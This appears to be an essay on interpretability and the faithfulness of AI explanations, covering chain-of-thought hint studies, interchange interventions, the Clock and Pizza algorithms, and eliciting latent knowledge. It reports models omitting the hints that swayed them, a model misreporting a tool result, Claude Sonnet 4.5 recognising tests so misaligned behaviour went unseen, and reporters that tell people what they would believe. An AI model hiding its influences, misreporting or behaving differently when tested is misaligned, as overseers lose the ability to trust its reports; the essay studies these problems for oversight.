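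The model's internal features suggest a different method, in which two routes run in parallel and neither carries a 1. One route estimates the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "a sum near 92". The other handles only the last digits, using a feature that works like an addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. If "near 92" means roughly 88 to 97, the only candidate ending in 5 is 95.

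According to the paper, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. It could therefore give a false account without intending to mislead.

Both methods give the right answer to every sum, so testing Haiku on more sums would never expose the error in its explanation, but an intervention could. Suppose researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "1 plus 2". Under the method Haiku described, the last digit becomes 3 with nothing to carry, and the tens add up to 8, so the answer should be 83. Under the two-route method, the answer should end in 3 and be near 92, which gives 93.

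### What written reasoning leaves out

Haiku gave its explanation after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it can still omit something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested for such omissions in a study that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

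Those models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models and found 10,276 cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, which was always wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible changes to the model.

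The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, found acknowledgments in 82.6% of the same cases. For hints from a professor, it found them in 97.3% of cases, while Sonnet found them in 53.9%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then gives an unrelated reason for its answer. I wouldn't read much into comparisons between studies that use different judges. Another study of hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found no acknowledgment in either the reasoning or the answer in 11.8% of influenced cases.

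Later work has moved from planted exam hints to information that an assistant might come across in real use. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and then asked about topics such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They counted a chain of thought as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model was open less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model was also open less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is a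 problem for people overseeing agents, because agents get much of their information through tools.

Ordinary training can produce a model that doesn't mention what influenced its answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. The model increasingly followed the hints, including wrong ones, but rarely mentioned them. The activations may reveal more than the text does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied to a model's activations before it wrote anything predicted whether it would use a hint. They did so as accurately as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

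### Turning a rationale into a prediction

Researchers can test a rationale if it predicts that some change would have led to a different result. The prompt is the easiest thing to change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and tests explanations for it by changing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameters were named "max" and "min", which may have misled it. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt, and in 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

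Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read activations help predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions for either target model. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

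Editing the prompt tests what the behaviour depends on, but not the steps between the prompt and the behaviour. To test those, researchers restate the rationale as a claim about an intermediate variable. For example, if the refund model writes that it refused a refund because the customer was lying, the claim is that it worked out whether the customer was lying and that its decision depended on the result. The researchers look for where the activations might encode this result, perhaps with a probe. They then replace the activation there with one from an honest message and let the model continue. If the rationale is right and they have found the right place, the model should now grant the refund. If it still refuses, the rationale may be false, or they may have looked in the wrong place.

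### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make this procedure precise. They write the proposed explanation as a small algorithm C and compare it with the network N. An interchange intervention runs both on a base input a, but gives an intermediate variable S in the algorithm, and the matching location L in the network, the values they would have on a second input a′. The explanation passes if

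C with S taken from a′, run on a = N with L taken from a′, run on a

for every pair of inputs.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that location L holds x + y and the network then adds z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the second input, the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis passes one test, but that pair of inputs can't rule out some obvious alternatives, as the table shows.

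| What L actually holds | Output, second input (4, 5, 6) | Output, second input (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

The second pair separates all five. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring agreement on every pair. With language models, however, researchers can test only a sample of pairs, so they need to choose ones on which the plausible alternatives disagree.

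Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy,

accuracy = (interventions where both outputs agree) / (all interventions tested).

Accuracy under interventions can be low even when a network's ordinary answers are all correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer on all four possible inputs to a logic problem. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network disagrees with the algorithm on 6 of the 32 interventions, for an accuracy of 81.25%. Eight of the interventions use the same input twice and so change nothing. Without them, the accuracy is 18 out of 24, or 75%.

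A hypothesis with a perfect score may also be uninformative. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers. The hypothesis that some part of the activations determines the final sum scored perfectly at every layer, but it explains almost nothing about how the model adds. More informative hypotheses, for example that the model had already added the first two numbers, were only partly accurate in the middle layers. A rationale can therefore be roughly right about a model without being right on every input.

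### Attribution graphs

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis, and an attribution graph can suggest one by estimating how the features active on a particular prompt contributed to the output. The Anthropic researchers first trained a replacement for Haiku's MLP layers, made of 30 million sparse features. The replacement is imperfect, so on each prompt they add error nodes, which supply the difference between its output and the original's. They also fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and they can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. They then remove the minor contributions and group similar features by hand.

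Suppose the node for answering "95" receives 4 units from "ends in 5", 3 from "near 92" and 1 from an error node. An eighth of its input comes from computation that nobody has interpreted. The graph also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In one graph about antonyms, an important interaction between "antonym" and "large" seemed to work by changing attention, so the graph missed it.

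*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The successes include cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku performed the steps it wrote down, and cases where it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it by intervening in the original model. Some of these checks are not fully independent of the graph. The method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, which guarantees that the direct effects on features there will match the graph. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output.

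### The misreported tool result

The earlier case in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its tool had returned 492 shows how a graph can check a verbal description. The NLA's description suggested that the model had reused its own earlier answer. If so, a representation of 491 should exist before the tool call and contribute to the final answer.

The attribution graph supported both predictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. When the model gave its answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to its own earlier result. The graph therefore also showed that the model did not simply ignore the tool.

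An intervention would give stronger evidence. Researchers could replace the early "ends in 91" features with "ends in 37" features. The model should then report something like 437 if it reuses its earlier result, but still report 491 if it recalculates the sum at the end. Neither result would explain why the model used its own arithmetic instead of the tool's result.

### How interventions mislead

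An intervention can fail to change the output even when the model normally uses the part that researchers altered. Suppose one component of the refund model detects lying and lowers the refund score by 5, and a backup does the same only when the first is inactive. Removing the first component leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it did nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work that found such backup behaviour in large language models. Researchers can avoid this problem by holding later components at their normal values during the intervention, as in the word-swapping experiments with the Jacobian lens.

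An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, by pushing the model into a state it would never reach by itself. In one of the Haiku experiments, researchers swapped the operation "antonym" for "synonym" and had to apply the new features at six times their normal strength. The model then produced synonyms, but the strength required suggests that the features were only part of the mechanism. Interchange interventions avoid arbitrary strengths by copying values from a real run. However, researchers often copy only one direction of an activation, and the result may not resemble the activation from either run.

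### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues show how copying one direction can create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first hidden value has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

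Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher copies in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same result the researcher would get if the network stored its input along that direction. But neither of the first two hidden values carried the signal to the output in the original run. The first differs between the two inputs, and the intervention transferred part of that difference to the second, which can affect the output.

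They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents the order of the names. This method, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which direction to copy. Copying it from a sentence with the names reversed should make the model favour "John". The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

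| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction seems to matter, but copying the entire MLP activation doesn't help at all, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of its effect. The residual stream direction passes the same check.

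Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good explanations. Their example is the direction of the third hidden value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove the disconnected part of this direction and copy along what remains, the output changes from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining direction at its reduced length. The formula for copying requires a direction of length 1, and copying along the rescaled direction changes the output to 5. Rescaling the supposedly illusory direction after the same removal also gives 5, so the toy network can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in this network,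 because rotating the hidden values would reverse their roles.

Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the experiments. They regard a direction that changes 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also point out that a small change can look like a large reduction in preference. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference roughly halves, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may have been fitted only to produce one particular answer.

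They also reject the word "illusion", correctly noting that the effects are real facts about how the network responds. But those effects don't establish what the model did before anyone intervened. The whole-MLP result is good evidence that this direction wasn't carrying the information before the intervention, unless two parts of the layer normally cancel each other out, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely. Researchers can address both sides' concerns by fitting directions on many examples, testing them on new ones, and checking whether the whole component has an effect.

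### The right direction with the wrong name

A direction that passes all these checks affects the model's output, but its English name may still be wrong. The refund model's "angry customer" feature, for example, also responds to late birthday presents but not to sarcasm. Suppose researchers copy this feature from various messages into a neutral one.

| Message the value comes from | Prediction from "angry customer" | Actual result |
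|---|---|---|
| Openly angry | More refunds | More refunds |
| Neutral | No change | No change |
| Polite, late birthday present | No change | More refunds |
| Angry but sarcastic | More refunds | No change |

A researcher who uses only the first two kinds of message will find that every result fits the label. The intervention shows that the feature affects refunds, but the test could not have shown that the label was wrong.

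*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes a stricter test that uses both inputs the label covers and inputs it excludes. For a neuron labelled "years", the test uses the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is either a year or an unrelated word such as "college". If the neuron represents the year, copying its activation from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another should change the answer to match the copied year. Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a neuron's activation can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little or no effect on tasks that use that concept.

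The name of Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature is better supported than most because it also fits a case where no sum is visible. The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the year 1995 would come next. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so predicting the year means adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. No one could have predicted that change from a label such as "plus sign between two numbers". But both sums carry a 1, so the swap doesn't distinguish the method Haiku used from the one it described.

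## Why several descriptions can fit the same computation

A better-chosen swap would distinguish between the two accounts of Haiku's addition. In other cases, several descriptions pass every standard test, and under certain assumptions one can prove that they always will. The clearest examples come from networks small enough to examine completely.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, the count starts over after a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, where 0 follows 112. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

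They then worked out its method from the weights. The network places each number a on a circle, at the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. It uses five circles at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle it adds the angles for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

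sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Each possible answer c then gets the score

α₁ cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + α₅ cos(w₅(a + b − c)),

where each α is the weight of one circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, but a single circle leaves very little margin. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five circles weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one about 1.4.

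The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's slightly improved the network's predictions. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it a little.

### A different algorithm on the same circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. This method requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do. In another network, they fixed the attention so it didn't depend on the input. That network also placed the numbers on circles but used a method nobody had described before, which they call the Pizza.

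The Pizza method takes the point halfway between a and b. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 2, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the nearest line. The score for an answer on one circle is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. On the 12-hour clock, the two methods give these scores to the correct answer, 4:

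| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails on 11 + 5 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, as it is for every other opposite pair. The trained network avoided this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left in place and 91.4% of the time with three.

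A researcher who expected a Clock could easily have mistaken this network for one. The numbers lie on circles, the outputs are periodic, and the Clock formula explains about 75% of the variation in the scores on each circle. Without the Pizza formula, which explains about 99%, the Clock formula might have been accepted as a rough but correct account. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues also compared how sensitive the output was to each of the two inputs, and found that the sensitivities were nearly identical in the Pizza network but quite different in the Clock network.

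The original result still holds, since the ordinary network did use the Clock method. But changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it between the Clock and Pizza methods, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel or used more complicated methods. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that has the same task and nearly the same design.

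### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

The Clock and the Pizza describe different networks, and a test can distinguish them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for incompatible explanations of a single network that all pass the field's usual tests. Their network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

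In a simplified example, one neuron adds two inputs. To interpret it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which the neuron counts as "on", and the ambiguity arises from this choice.

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | on | on |

The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" with the lower cut-off and "both inputs are 1" with the higher cut-off. Its activations fit both descriptions equally well.

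Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that still computed XOR correctly after they deleted everything else. On average, each part had about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. The researchers also started from two candidate formulas for XOR and searched the network for places that matched them perfectly under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each formula. The two searches gave about 45,700 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. This count excludes variants that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

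Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question rejecting a completely different account just because it uses one more neuron. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

XOR has only four possible inputs, though, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. A language model's task has many more inputs. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute up to four logic functions in parallel, which suggests that richer tasks help, but it is unclear whether they help enough. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced those layers' output. Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone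 who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

### When the map does the work

An interchange intervention needs a rule for translating a network's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this rule an alignment map. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activation space and then select some of the new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm matches any network perfectly, for all interventions that copy values from other runs, given five assumptions:

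- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers to the task, as the algorithm does.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, although they note settings where the second or third fails.

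The problem comes mainly from the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activation and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. After an intervention, it can select an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The network contributes little more than a unique code for each input. For the refund model, an algorithm that starts by checking whether the customer is angry and one that starts by counting the letters in the message would both get a perfect score, as long as each reached the same decisions as the model.

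The experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. In one, models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names. With a complicated enough map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models almost perfectly, even when their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, so before then the map must have supplied the ability. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes.

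### The diamond and the camera

The same ambiguity matters more when a model has to answer questions about what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. But a plan might let a robber take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image of it. To predict the fake image correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, and the problem is to get it to report the tampering.

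The obvious approach is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's activations. People provide the correct answers for simple situations where they are sure what happened. This training could produce the intended reporter, a direct translator, which finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

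| Situation | Footage shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Robber takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| Robber takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, and people can't label examples like that one correctly because the footage is misleading to them too. On all the examples people can label correctly, both reporters make the same predictions and have the same training loss. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower training loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

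A difference in world models can also make the human simulator easier to learn than the translator. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each point in space. The translator then needs only a short rule that searches those points for a diamond. If the predictor instead uses categories that match nothing people recognise, the rule for getting from them to "the diamond is in the room" could be very long. The simulator needs only the footage, which looks the same whatever concepts the predictor uses, and a model of how people interpret footage, so its length doesn't grow as the predictor's concepts diverge from human ones. Once the translation rule is longer than the simulator, any preference for simplicity in training will favour the simulator.

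### Two attempts to get the translator

One remedy is to collect better data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. In this case, a reporter that imitates the observers gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

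But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws would do just as well in training, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to extend what people understand, which would expose more of these reporters. They worry that explaining everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training it did.

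The other remedy penalises reporters for the computation they use. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator can reuse the result, while a simulator has to reason from the footage again. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy to answer from footage, because the simulator then needs little computation, while the translator may need more as the predictor grows. Training on many questions that are hard for a simulator might fix this, and Christiano and colleagues say they have more hope of overcoming this counterexample than their earlier ones.

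The report rejects a proposal if there is one possible situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. It is therefore a good argument that these training methods come with no guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often they would produce a human simulator. A related failure has occurred in practice, when verbalizers described invented people the target model had never learned about.

### Translating without a dictionary

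The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more general version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as", and each reading of "gavagai" can be kept consistent by translating that phrase differently. Quine concluded that even complete evidence about what people say would fit several translations, and that no fact determines which is correct.

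More examples may not help, because a change in one part of a translation can make up for a change in another. The relabelled verbalizer and reconstructor described earlier work the same way. But Quine's linguist could only observe behaviour, while researchers can also look inside a model and change what they find there. The differences between Quine's rival translations also hardly matter in practice, since a guard who reports a stage in the life of a diamond is as useful as one who reports a diamond. The human simulator is a worse problem because its answer about whether the diamond is still there differs from the translator's.

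Logic gives a reason to worry even about a reporter that is certain to be a translator of some kind. In logic, a sentence is true relative to an interpretation, which is a choice of what its words refer to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that for any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, some interpretation makes them all true. If training rewards a reporter for making people's answers come out true, the reporter can therefore succeed by interpreting "diamond" as referring to whatever part of the predictor makes those answers true, whether or not the predictor uses that part to represent diamonds.

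Collecting more human answers reduces the number of features that match them by chance, but a more flexible reporter, the part that translates the predictor's features into answers, can quickly cancel that gain. Suppose a predictor has a million unrelated on-off features, and people have answered 10 yes-or-no questions. About a thousand features will match all 10 answers by chance (1,000,000/2¹⁰). With 30 answers, a chance match becomes very unlikely. But if the reporter may also use the majority vote of any three features, it has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and about 155 million of them will match all 30 answers.

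This is a reason to also train reporters on what researchers have established about particular parts of the predictor, so that "diamond" can't refer to whatever happens to fit. A reporter trained this way would also learn the researchers' mistakes.

### Allowing only simple maps

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to keep alignment maps linear. In their sentence-completion experiments, the success of linear maps roughly tracked the model's ability during training, while complicated maps succeeded throughout training. The Othello network also supports using simple maps, since the simpler readout was part of the reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" over black and white.

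If we accept this reply, the result depends on an assumption about how models store concepts, and the test can't check that assumption. If a model stores a concept in some other way, a linear map will miss it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to believe that linear maps suit their models but admit they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task.

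Simplicity is also least reliable for the concepts this kind of work most needs to find, which are those far from any human concept. The correct translation of such a concept may be long, so preferring short translations could select a familiar approximation or a human simulator instead. The preference helps when a model's concept is close to a human one, because the correct translation is then probably short.

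### Predicting new cases

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues found this when they trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, and it no longer matched the algorithm well on sentences with different names. The choice of new examples matters, because the maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names.

The test cases must also be ones for which the rival descriptions give different predictions. For the Clock and the Pizza, testing 11 + 5 once is more informative than testing any number of sums like 2 + 2.

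Prediction can't distinguish between descriptions that agree on every case researchers can check. In the vault example, the descriptions differ when the footage fools everyone, which is a case researchers can't check. In a laboratory, they can avoid this problem by building a model whose hidden knowledge they already know, but they then have to assume that a reporter that is honest there will stay honest elsewhere.

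### Judging descriptions by their use

Researchers could also stop looking for a single correct description. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model.

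In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) defend a practical version of this view. Their team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures its progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a larger safety goal. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. When the purpose is to understand something, the proxy task can be to test a prediction that could turn out false.

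The main example is a pre-deployment audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nobody could fully explain what the model was doing, but the audit uncovered behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

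*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, though more ambitious work might yet succeed. It also warns that a method can do well on a proxy without achieving the real goal. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model openly decides to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

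It still matters to some extent which description is right. The 8% figure is informative only if the subtraction worked by making the model less suspicious of tests. If it just made the model more willing to misbehave, the figure would mean something else. The post describes this kind of side effect as a core difficulty. When rival descriptions lead to the same decision, it can be enough for a description to be useful, even if it isn't the only one that fits, but here the rival descriptions might lead to different decisions.

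Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at different levels of abstraction. Describing several levels fits the idea that more than one description can be correct, just as a program's purpose and its machine code can both be described accurately. But Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency, including the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down, rather than whether unique explanations exist.

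Some of this urgent work needs more than a useful description. According to Lindsey, investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a model attacked a live system, and the evidence fits two accounts, that it believed it was in a simulation or that it knew the system was real. The first account calls for giving the model clearer information about where it is operating, and the second for changing what it is willing to do. Investigators who can't tell which account is right would have to fix both problems or find a situation in which the two accounts predict different behaviour.
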